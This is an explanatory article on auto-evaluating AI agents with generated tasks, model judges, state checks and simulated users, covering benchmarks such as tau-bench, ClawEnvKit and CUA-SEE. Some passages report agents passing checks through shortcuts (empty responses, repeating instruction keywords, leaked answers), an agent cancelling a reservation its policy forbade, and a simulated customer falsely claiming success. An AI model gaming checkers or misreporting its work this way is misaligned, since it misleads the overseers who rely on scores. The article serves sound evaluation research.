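# Auto-evaluation by AI agents: measuring agent performance with generated interactions

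## What auto-evaluation is and what a score has to establish

Auto-evaluation measures how well an AI agent works by having AI models do most of the testing. Models write the tasks, play the agent's users and sometimes build the software it works on. Another model or an ordinary program then scores what the agent did. Developers use auto-evaluation because the older method, in which people talk to the agent and read the results, is slow and expensive, and they have to repeat it whenever they change the agent. The result is usually a single number, such as a success rate of 60%. Several fallible steps produce that number, and most of the subject concerns what can go wrong in them.

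### Agents and their surroundings

An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function in other software, such as one that looks up a booking, runs a program, or issues a refund. The model writes a request, and the code around the model executes it and adds the result to the model's input before the next step. Developers call this code the harness or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats the harness and the model as a single thing to measure, since neither acts without the other.

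The environment is the software, data and tools that the agent acts on. For an airline's support agent, it might be a database of customers, flights and reservations, plus the functions that read and change it. An episode is one complete run of the agent on one task. The trajectory is the record of that episode, including messages, tool calls and results. (Anthropic calls an episode a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript".) What the agent says in the trajectory may not match the environment. For example, it may end a conversation by writing that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

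### Why an answer key does not suffice

The traditional test for a language model is a fixed list of questions with an answer key, and the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next. In a test of an agent, the agent's actions change what it meets next. If it cancels the wrong reservation at step three, the database is different at step four, and the customer probably responds differently too. *Multi²* (2026), a study of agents in interactive environments, leaves out mathematics and code-writing tests because they check a final output against a static specification. Such tests do little to measure whether an agent can avoid forbidden actions or recover from half-finished work, and they don't show errors compounding.

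One compromise is to record people doing the task and test the agent against the recording. The agent receives the first few steps of a human demonstration and has to predict the next one. Every test item starts from the human's path, so the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, object that this method ignores the consequences of the agent's own sequence of decisions and penalizes workable routes that differ from the demonstrator's.

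A good score on static questions may not predict how well an agent acts. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested tool-using agents on static decisions, on single actions and on workflows whose later steps depend on earlier ones, and found gaps between these levels. Knowing the right decision is apparently a different skill from gathering the evidence for it and then carrying it out in order.

The test therefore has to be live, with an environment that responds to the agent's actions and, if the job involves a customer, someone who answers its messages. Nobody can prepare an answer key for every path such an episode might take, so test designers can at best specify the outcome it should reach.

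### The parts of an auto-evaluation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, shows the parts of auto-evaluation clearly, though people still did some of the work.

- The task generator produces the situations. A task consists of a starting state, an instruction for the customer and, ideally, the correct end state. For τ-bench, GPT-4 wrote code that filled the databases, while people wrote the tasks. They ran a trial agent on each task and reworded the instruction until only one outcome was possible.
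- The environment in the airline half of the test holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with 13 tools. A policy document sets the rules. The tools enforce some of them (an unknown payment method returns an error) and leave others, such as baggage allowances, to the agent.
- The simulated user is a language model that plays the customer. It has its instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. The episode ends when it emits a stop signal.
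- The target agent is the agent whose performance the test measures. It has the policy and the tools, and no access to the customer's instruction or the correct end state.
- The scorer decides whether the episode succeeded.

In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. However the conversation goes, the only change to the database should be the return of the bottle, and the agent must have told her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. A state check is a program that compares the environment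 with a correct end state in this way.

The other common scorer is a judge, a language model that reads evidence about the episode and returns a verdict or score, usually by applying a rubric (a written list of criteria). *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates judges given a fixed set of evidence from agentic judges, which gather more before deciding. The difference matters when the trajectory lacks the decisive fact, such as whether a reservation exists. An agentic judge can query the database for the reservation, while an ordinary judge has to rely on the agent's claim.

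Newer tests automate more of the work. *T1-Bench* (2026) runs whole service conversations, from search and booking to cancellation, without human involvement during the test. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) also generates its tasks automatically. It covers ten domains and 173 tools, compared with two domains and 28 tools in τ-bench.

These parts can be arranged in two ways. In the first, one model or program grades another agent. In the second, the agent grades its own work, and it may also have set its own tasks. The two can overlap. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision, but the loop can include outside verifiers and critics. An agent that runs a test suite on its code has much better evidence than one that rereads the code and approves of it, though both are evaluating themselves.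 Asking which evidence comes from outside the model under test is therefore more informative than asking whether an agent grades itself.

Most of this took its present form in 2024. In April Pan and colleagues used models to score agents that operate websites and phones, reported 74.4% to 92.9% agreement with hand-written checks or human judgments, and used the scores to improve the agents. In June Yao and colleagues at Sierra released τ-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o, then among the best models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts was only about 25%. In October Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues used an agent as the judge in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). On 55 software-development tasks with 365 requirements, the agent's verdicts matched the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time,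 compared with 70% for a plain model judge.

### The oracle problem

The central difficulty in auto-evaluation is deciding automatically whether behaviour is correct, and software testers faced it long before language models. They call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. They report that researchers made great advances in automatically generating test inputs, but far fewer in automatically judging the resulting behaviour. When there is no specification to check the behaviour against, a person has to judge it.

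The makers of an agent benchmark write down the correct end state of every task, which gives them an oracle to check the agent's work against. A deployed service usually has no oracle, because nobody has recorded in advance what the database should look like after each request. Instead, a judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case where the substitution goes wrong. A customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Three scorers, each with different information, then evaluate the episode. The state check fails it because the database differs from the correct one. The judge passes it. The third scorer, a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a database change with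 whether one happened, labels it a premature commitment.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that 75% worked without a benchmark set. Among 31 survey respondents with deployed agents, 74% relied on people checking the output, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used rules, with many using more than one method. Many real tasks have no quick check, which helps explain these figures and seems likely to remain true. Coding agents were an exception, since their code can be compiled and tested. One team's insurance agents got feedback only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and dates from 2025.

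Auto-evaluation partly solves this problem, because a model that generates a task can also generate the end state that counts as correct. If that end state is wrong, every score that depends on it is wrong too.

### Reliability, validity and the two kinds of error

In measurement theory, an instrument is reliable if it gives the same result under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows how an instrument can be reliable without being valid, using the example of a judge that compares two answers and always prefers the first. Its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Real judges show a milder form of this problem. Im's judge, for example, repeated its verdict on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the state-based score on 56.2%.

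Validity is harder to establish because it refers to something outside the instrument. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure for judges, with two conditions that a repeatability check doesn't cover. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and it should change when a minimal edit alters that quality.

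*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides validity for agent benchmarks into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer returns a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Either can fail, even when the scorer checks the final state of the database. Some τ-bench tasks ask for something the policy forbids, so the correct result is an unchanged database, which an agent that returns empty responses also produces. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the agent built on GPT-4o. A scorer can also make the opposite error and fail an agent that solved the customer's problem. Anthropic reports that on a later version of the test, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in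 the policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen, but was marked as failing.

A scorer can thus be wrong in two directions, and a table keeps them apart. The letters stand for numbers of episodes.

| | Episode truly succeeded | Episode truly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes it | true pass (a) | false pass (b) |
| Scorer fails it | false fail (c) | true fail (d) |

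Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the scorer passes, a / (a + c). Specificity is the share of true failures that it fails, d / (b + d). Barr and colleagues define logical versions of these two measures for an oracle. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (no false passes) and complete if it accepts everything correct (no false fails). They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

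Readers need to know the denominator of a published error rate to interpret it. Im estimates that the judge, a small model from 2025, gave false passes in 39.9% of all episodes and false fails in 1.8%. Human labels marked only about 43% of episodes as failures, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures, a specificity of about 8%. A reader who took 39.9% for the share of failures the judge passed would think it far better than it was.

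The column headings in the table also depend on knowing the ground truth, which Barr and colleagues define as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer. Outside trivial cases, nobody has access to it. In practice, human labels take its place, but people disagree. Pairs of expert evaluators in Zhuge and colleagues' study disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their verdicts before discussing the cases.

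### An invented example: the airline agent

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An airline has built a support agent that can book, change and cancel reservations. A model generates 100 tasks, each with an instruction for a simulated customer. Because the agent behaves differently from run to run, it attempts each task four times, for a total of 400 episodes. A judge reads each trajectory and passes 240, so the developers record a success rate of 60%.

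The 60% score reflects only the judge's verdicts, which fix the table's row totals at a + b = 240 and c + d = 160 but leave its column totals unknown. Without some knowledge of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of episodes that truly succeeded could be anything from 0 to 400.

Even with a perfect judge, other doubts would remain. Some of the 100 tasks may be broken, or so easy that an agent could pass them by doing nothing. The four attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 episodes provide less information than 400 different tasks would. The customers were language models, which may explain themselves more patiently than a passenger stuck at a gate. The airline wants to know what share of its passengers' requests the agent would handle correctly, but so far it only has a count of one judge's verdicts on conversations between the agent and simulated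 customers.

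## Generating tasks and environments whose outcome can be checked

The airline's developers need 100 tasks whose correct outcome they know in advance. A model can write these in minutes, but that doesn't make them a good test. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which concerns benchmarks for tool-using agents, lists three properties the tasks should have. Each task should be valid, meaning that a program can check the outcome and that the outcome it checks for is the right one. The set should cover the different sequences of tool calls the job involves, rather than many near-copies of one. The tasks should also separate strong agents from weak ones, which they cannot do if every agent passes or every agent fails. People write invalid tasks too, including dozens that reviewers later found in τ-bench.

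### From a description to a running test

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) presents a four-step pipeline that writes tasks together with their checks for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with a person's email, calendar and files. Given a plain request, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty, the pipeline produces an instruction, a set of tools with a log of every call, and a weighted list of checks.

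1. A model splits the request into actions the agent must take, objects that must exist and constraints it must respect. A request about scheduling might yield "create an event" as an action and "delete no existing event" as a constraint.
2. A model proposes tools and data. It picks from a library of mock services, which imitate email, calendars and similar software on the test machine, and fills them with records. If the library lacks a service, the model designs one with four to seven functions, the pipeline starts and tests it, and the user confirms it.
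3. A model writes the instruction and the checks. Most checks are small programs that look for a call in the log, a word in the agent's final message or a file on disk. A judge scores the rest, with at most 55% of the weight (65% when the task depends on files). For variety, the pipeline rotates the tool function that each task must feature and shows the model the names of the last ten tasks.
4. A validator rejects broken tasks. It runs 12 structural tests, for example that the weights add up to 1 and that no action is both required and forbidden. It confirms that everything from step 1 appears in the task or its checks. Finally, one call to a model looks for impossible requests, such as fetching tomorrow's email. The pipeline regenerates a failed task up to three times and then discards it.

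These checks are deliberately weaker than the state check in τ-bench. A model can write "the agent called the function that sends email" without working out what every action does to the environment, which it would have to do to write down the correct end state. The drawback is that some of the score depends on the agent's calls and wording, which are only signs of success.

During the test, the mock services return errors or delays on a quarter of calls. The score of an episode is

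safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

where safety is 0 if the agent did something forbidden and 1 otherwise, completion is the weighted total of the checks, and robustness is the share of those errors from which the agent recovered.

The pipeline produced 1,040 environments in 24 categories in 18 hours, for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. Li and colleagues assume a person needs two hours per task, so a hand-written set of 104 would take 208 hours. Their evidence of quality is limited. All the environments passed the structural validator because the pipeline discards any that fail. A model judge rated the generated tasks slightly above hand-written ones for clarity (3.54 against 3.38 out of 5) and for coherence between the instruction, the tools and the checks (0.59 against 0.51). The coherence comparison was uneven because the judge could not see the scoring code of the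 hand-written tasks.

They also looked for false fails by reading all 52 episodes in which an agent made at least ten tool calls and still scored below 0.4. They found no valid solutions, and in 43 of the episodes the agent had used a wrong parameter name. This is useful evidence about false fails, but it would miss agents that solved a task in fewer than ten calls by an unexpected route, and it does not cover false passes.

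### What a generated task should survive before anyone uses it

Solving a task is a more demanding test of solvability than asking a model whether it can be solved. The generator writes a reference solution, and the developers run it against the real checker. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents build entire benchmarks and tested solvers only after the reference solution scored at least 0.9. Running the reference solution exposes impossible tasks, environments that crash and checkers that reject correct work. For the airline, a script would make the right cancellation and confirm that the checker passes it.

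A checker that passes everything would also pass the reference solution, so the second run should use an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues trace most task validity failures to shortcuts and impossible tasks. The agent that beat GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks by returning empty responses exploited a simple shortcut.

One of ClawEnvKit's published examples has a similar flaw. The task is to recover a corrupted database from its journal and report the result. Of the completion score, 35% comes from the words "WAL", "journal" and "recovery" in the agent's message, 10% from "checkpoint" and "integrity", 5% from the existence of a file, and 50% from a judge. Four of those five words appear in the instruction, so an agent that only repeated the instruction would earn 40% for completion if the judge gave it nothing. The task uses no mock services, so no errors occur and robustness is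 1 by default. The total is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, just above the default threshold of 0.5 for counting a run as solved. Testing the task with such an agent would have taken almost no effort and exposed the problem.

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests each checker as it is built. The checker must distinguish the state before the work from a completed state that a second agent constructs independently. The paper also tests individual checks on states that are wrong in one particular way, because a real agent seldom leaves the environment untouched and more often does something plausible but wrong, such as cancelling the wrong reservation. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents write tasks, suggests an exercise that can be done without a computer: listing every assertion in the checker,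 crossing out those that a well-formed file of wrong values would satisfy, and seeing what remains.

Generated benchmarks need a separate check for leaked answers. In Li, Jin and colleagues' study, a reviewing model found that files the solvers could read contained notes giving away a generated benchmark's answers. The solvers scored near the maximum, as they would have on an easy task, so the scores alone were not enough to distinguish a leak from an easy task.

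Running the reference solution several times can expose intermittent faults in the environment or the checker. If it passes four times and fails the fifth, one of those two is at fault, because the solution hasn't changed. These faults are easier to identify before testing the target agent, because variation in the agent's results could also come from the agent itself.

The target agent never solves some tasks. Li, Jin and colleagues point out that a low score is weak evidence of difficulty, since a broken task, an unsatisfiable requirement and a faulty checker all produce the same score. A generator that earns credit for hard tasks can also earn it by making tasks impossible. If a stronger agent succeeds, that shows the task is solvable from the information an agent receives. A reference solution may not show this, because it may rely on something only its writer knew. However, requiring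 a stronger agent to succeed discards any task the stronger agent can't solve, and a developer whose target is already the best model available may have no stronger agent to use.

### Revising a task until the difficulty fits

AutoInteract, another part of Li, Jin and colleagues' work, repeats the comparison between a weaker and a stronger solver in a loop. It is designed to make training data, but the same procedure can produce tests. It starts from programming tasks that already have a reference solution and executable tests. It keeps the tasks, solutions and tests unchanged, and changes only how a simulated user reveals the task over a conversation.

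A controller model plans the conversation, and two other models act it out as user and assistant. An evaluator then checks for leaked information and unrealistic dialogue, and has a weak solver (the model the developers intend to train) and a strong solver each answer three times. The original tests score the answers, and the conversation is kept only if the weak solver averages at most 40% and the strong solver at least 70%. Otherwise, the controller receives the reason for the rejection and revises its plan, up to five times.

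In one example, the first conversation identified the code that needed changing, and the weak solver scored 67%. The second version removed that clue but also left out an example file and the expected behaviour, so the strong solver's score fell to 67%. The third version restored the file and the expected behaviour without revealing the fix. The weak solver scored 25% and the strong solver 100%, and the loop accepted this version.

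Revision raised the share of self-contained programming problems that were accepted from 9.4% after the first draft to 28.1% after five revisions, and the share of repairs to existing software from 26.6% to 50.9%. Among the first drafts, 83.2% of the programming problems failed because they were too easy, while 35.3% of the software repairs failed because they leaked details of the solution.

The method depended heavily on its executable tests. When Li, Jin and colleagues replaced them with a model judge during data generation, a small model trained on the resulting data averaged 25.0 across their benchmarks, compared with 34.0 for the full method. Also removing the conversations and the realistic users lowered the average only slightly more, to 24.7. Training results measure task quality only indirectly, but the nine-point drop is hard to explain unless the judge let bad tasks through.

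Filtering in this way changes what a score means. Suppose the airline keeps only tasks that its agent fails at least 60% of the time. The agent's success rate on them will be low because the developers chose hard tasks, and it won't measure the share of passengers' requests that the agent handles correctly. A filtered set is good for comparing agents and finding weaknesses, but estimating performance in service also requires easy requests, in roughly the proportions passengers make them.

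### How often agents misjudge difficulty

Writing a task of a chosen difficulty is hard. In AutoDataBench, each of five frontier models received an existing task and the record of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each then had 45 minutes to write a new task that would provoke the same behaviour. The target attempted the new task six times, and the task counted only if the target solved it at least once and at most four times.

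Only 14.6% to 25.0% of the deliveries fell in that range, depending on the author. The authors were much better at provoking the behaviour they aimed for. Tasks that met the other criteria had between 70% and 97% of the required coverage.

In one successful case, the original task was to find one urgent email and post a summary, which the target did in all six attempts. The model Kimi K3 replaced this task with a shift handover, in which the agent reads a series of alert emails and lists the critical incidents that are still open. A later email may have closed an earlier incident. The target solved this version in two of six attempts.

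Luo and colleagues read every authoring session and found the same mistakes in all five models. The models would run a draft once, make one large change based on the result, and deliver the task without testing it again. They would add a hidden condition that made the task hard, then state it in the instruction to be fair, which made the task easy again. They also added steps and tightened tolerances when the task needed a decision that calls for judgement. The quickest way to match the difficulty of the original task was to stay close to it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing tasks for itself, placed the most in range (12 of 48), but the reviewing judge disqualified seven of those 12 for defects.

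More time helped. With 180 minutes in place of 45, Kimi K3's overall score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 out of 1. The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so time may not deserve all the credit. The cost per usable task barely moved, from $11.88 to $12.62, and across the five authors it ranged from about $5 to $28. Set against ClawEnvKit's 8 cents, that is roughly what it costs to aim a task at a measured difficulty instead of accepting whatever passes a structural check. (The jobs differ, so the comparison is loose.)

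Six attempts also give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. If the target solves a task exactly half the time, it will by chance get zero, five or six successes one time in eight, and the benchmark will reject the task. If it solves a task 90% of the time, the benchmark will still accept the task about 11% of the time. Developers who select tasks from a few runs should therefore measure them again on fresh runs before quoting a success rate, because some of the selected tasks only looked hard.

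### Tests that change as agents improve

Even a well-calibrated test becomes less useful as agents improve. OSWorld is a popular benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The model Kimi-K2.6 already scored 89% on 100 OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that the existing tasks used less than 20% of the software's features. Their system, CUA-SEE, rewrites the tasks and their checkers in rounds, using records of how agents performed in the previous round.

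One of its two ways of rewriting a task is benchmark evolution, which makes a shared test harder and broader. It pools the trajectories of several agents and sorts the tasks into those that all agents master, those that distinguish between agents, and those with unreliable results. It then writes a new version of each suitable task, which must keep the original's central demand and add something measurable, such as a stricter value or a feature the test has not yet covered.

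Diagnostic evolution looks for the point where a single agent starts to fail. It rates tasks from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of demand, such as precision or reasoning about the current state. It raises the demand after a clean success and lowers it after a clean failure. When the result is ambiguous, it removes distractions or runs the task again. In one case, Gemini-3.5-Flash did most of an image-editing task correctly, and the next task tested only the operation in doubt, setting an exact opacity.

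When a task changes, a model keeps, modifies or removes each inherited check and adds checks for new requirements. The checks read the program's internal state wherever it is accessible.

Five agents attempted all 100 descendants in each of four rounds, with at most 50 steps per episode. The averages over the five agents were as follows.

| Round | Mean score | Tasks solved in full | Steps per episode | Software operations covered |
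|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original tasks) | 77.6 | 77.6% | 19.5 | 127 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 27.4 | 235 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 32.7 | 311 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 37.4 | 391 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 39.3 | 464 |

The fall from 60.6 to 47.5 is over rounds 1 to 4, while the 3.65-fold growth in coverage is relative to the original tasks.

Human reviewers agreed with the checkers' verdicts on 84.0% of the 400 Kimi trajectories they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.640. The disagreements came mainly from program state the checkers could not fully read and requirements they only partly covered.

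Scores from different rounds can be compared only with caution. The same five agents took every round, so the fall in scores reflects the combined effect of the tasks, the checkers and the step limit, not a decline in the agents. The original tasks had all-or-nothing checkers and the later ones gave partial credit, so the change from round 0 to round 1 mixes two scales. The scale is more stable after that, but agreement between checkers and people rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, and a change in the checkers' errors can shift the mean score by itself. The step limit also affects the scores. By round 4, Qwen-3.7-Plus averaged 47.1 of the 50 allowed steps, so many of its episodes must have reached the limit or come close.

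The evolved tasks may also be especially hard for the agents that guided their evolution. Wang and colleagues used three of the five agents as guides, leaving out Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5. From round 0 to round 4, the three guiding agents lost 31 to 35 points and the other two lost 24 and 27, which suggests some tailoring. But the guiding agents started with higher scores, and from round 1 onwards the losses were similar (11 to 17 points for the guiding agents, 12 and 13 for the others). The later rounds, at least, appear to have become harder for all five agents.

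Developers can compare agents within a round, but a change in score between rounds may come from the tasks rather than the agent. If the airline's old agent scored 60% on last month's tasks and the new one scores 55% on this month's harder set, the new one may well be better. To compare them, developers can run both agents on the same round or keep a fixed set of tasks for testing every version.

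### Faults in the checkers

Even checkers written by experienced researchers make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 150 published episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models reviewed the screenshots and actions from every episode, and two groups of people reviewed those from 104 of them. The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had done the task in 10.7% of the episodes, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7% (figures are rounded).

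The faults differed with the type of checker. WebArena, a test of website navigation, relies partly on matching text and wrongly failed 5 of 23 episodes, including one where the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. OSWorld's state checks missed valid alternative solutions in 8 of 57 episodes, and one of its tasks was a question about the battery of a virtual machine that had none. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, and 5 of its 23 failures came from obstacles such as dead search engines and tests meant to block bots. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 episodes of WorkArena, where programs check particular records and fields in business software. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but the WorkArena result is encouraging for the airline, whose reservations are also records with fields.

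Dong and colleagues recommend that a checker test exactly what the instruction states, because a stricter checker rejects legitimate work and a looser one rewards shortcuts. They also recommend trying each checker on wrong solutions and on several correct ones, not just a single reference solution. A generator that writes only one solution is likely to write a checker that accepts only that one.

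If the airline's scorer were as faulty as these checkers, about 17 of its 160 failed episodes would really be successes and another 7 or 8 would come from broken tasks. Some of its 240 passes could also really be failures, but we can't estimate how many from the audit because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures.

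## Simulating the users the agent talks to

The airline now has tasks and checkers, but its agent still needs passengers to talk to. A language model plays the passengers, so its behavior affects the agent's results. An agent may succeed because it is good, or because the passenger volunteered all the information it needed. The simulation gap is the difference between an agent's performance with simulated users or tools and its performance with real ones.

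### How a simulated user works

A simulated user works from a private instruction. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), a test of simulated users, lists the parts of this instruction in τ-bench and its successors: a persona, a goal, the facts the customer knows, those she doesn't, and anything specific to the task. An instruction for the invented airline might read as follows.

- Goal: move tomorrow's flight to Saturday, but keep the original booking if the change costs more than $100.
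- Known facts: her name, her email address and her destination.
- Unknown facts: the reservation number and the fare class.
- Persona: in a hurry, writes short messages.
- Stopping rule: end the conversation once the agent has confirmed the change or clearly refused it.

The $100 limit fixes the passenger's decision in advance, so every run of the task has the same correct end state. The passenger doesn't know the reservation number, so the agent has to find the reservation some other way. Listing the number as unknown also instructs the model playing the passenger to admit that it doesn't know it, since the model might otherwise make one up.

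In τ-bench, the user model makes an opening request and answers the agent's messages until it sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the user model. The user model therefore words the same request differently each time, and a reliable agent should cope with that variation. In 2024, an average retail conversation cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the user model.

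Simulated users can also rate the service afterwards, as a customer would in a survey. τ-bench doesn't use them this way because it scores agents with a state check. A model can be good at playing the user in conversation but bad at rating the service, or the reverse.

### When the user departs from its instruction

The simplest fault in a simulated user is failing to follow its instructions. For *τ²-Bench*, an extension of τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two people read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The customer made at least one error in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Most errors were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations an error made the task impossible, for example a request that contradicted the customer's goal. At that rate, about 52 of the invented airline's 400 episodes would fail whatever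 the agent did, so simulated users can make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better.

The error rate was much lower, 16%, in a new set of telephone-support tasks, and only 6% of those conversations had a critical error. In these tasks, the user model could operate a simulated phone through tools. When the agent asked it to check whether airplane mode was on, it called a function and reported the result. Barres and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simulated phone, which is plausible, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

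Jain and Sandhu measured how much the choice of user model matters. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and ran 375 tasks with each of seven user models. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and on the 50 airline tasks from 64% to 92%. (About half of the overall spread comes from one user model, GPT-5.4-mini. With the other six, the average ranged from 72.0% to 79.6%.)

A judge also marked whether each simulated user had followed its instruction, and in 24.4% of the successful episodes the user had not. The most common violation was premature disclosure, as when a customer opens with her name and phone number before the agent has asked for them. The success rate was only about 4 points lower on average when this happened, but among successful episodes, the agent made about one fewer tool call. A developer who looks only at success rates won't notice that the agent had less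 to do.

The judge missed some violations. In the telephone tasks, a program compared the customer's actions with the required ones and found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a step. The judge had passed 23 of these on every criterion.

### Models that play the tools

The simulated phone and τ-bench's tools are programs that always return the same result for the same call on the same data. A language model can instead simulate the tools as well as the user. Yao and colleagues mention ToolEmu, a 2023 system in which a model invents the result of each tool call, mainly to expose dangerous behaviour by agents. Developers can use this method to test an agent with software that has no test copy.

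The drawback is that there is no underlying database. If the agent cancels a reservation at step three, the model's responses at step nine must still reflect the cancellation, and an ordinary state check has nothing to inspect at the end. In one of Jain and Sandhu's conversations, a simulated customer said her picture message had been sent, although the last check on the phone had returned a failure. The phone was a program, so its record contradicted her claim. If a model had been simulating the phone, the false success could have been recorded as the official result.

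Researchers know much less about the fidelity of simulated tools than of simulated users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that simulate environments, divides work on simulator validity into faithfulness to real users and structural properties such as efficiency. Neither category includes comparisons of simulated tools with the software they imitate. Until someone makes that comparison for a given tool, its simulated version seems better suited to finding possible failures than to estimating a success rate. A developer can then try to reproduce those failures on the real software.

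### Replacing the simulator with people

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 451 people in the United States read τ-bench's instructions and play the customers. Three separate groups of people each covered all 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the customers on the same tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, was the same throughout.

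They compared behaviour on four dimensions, mostly by counting words and patterns in the customer's messages.

- Communication style covers length, politeness and variety. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, and GPT-4o in 1.0%.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early. One person returning an air purifier took eight turns to get through the task, answering only what the agent asked. GPT-4o took three.
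- Clarification covers questions, doubt and pushback. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did (14.6% of turns against 7.3%).
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusation and changes of plan. People complained or repeated themselves, while simulators tended to suggest politely that they try something else. The counts include all turns, though, and not only those that follow a mistake by the agent.

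Each count becomes a similarity score. If M is the model's value and H is the human value, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two are equal. For GPT-4o's politeness it is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The average over the counts in a dimension gives that dimension's score, D1 to D4.

Two further components concern results. The first is the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the agent's success with simulated users and with people at each level of difficulty:

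ECE = Σ w_b × |sim_b − human_b|

Here b is a group of tasks of similar difficulty, w_b is its share of the tasks, and sim_b and human_b are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated users and with people. Errors in different groups can cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose half of the airline's tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated passengers, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With people, it succeeds on 80% and 40%. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 10 points.

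The second, Eval, compares ratings. It is 100 minus the average difference between the model's survey answers and the human ones, as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling.

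| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes, 100 × (1 − ECE) | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

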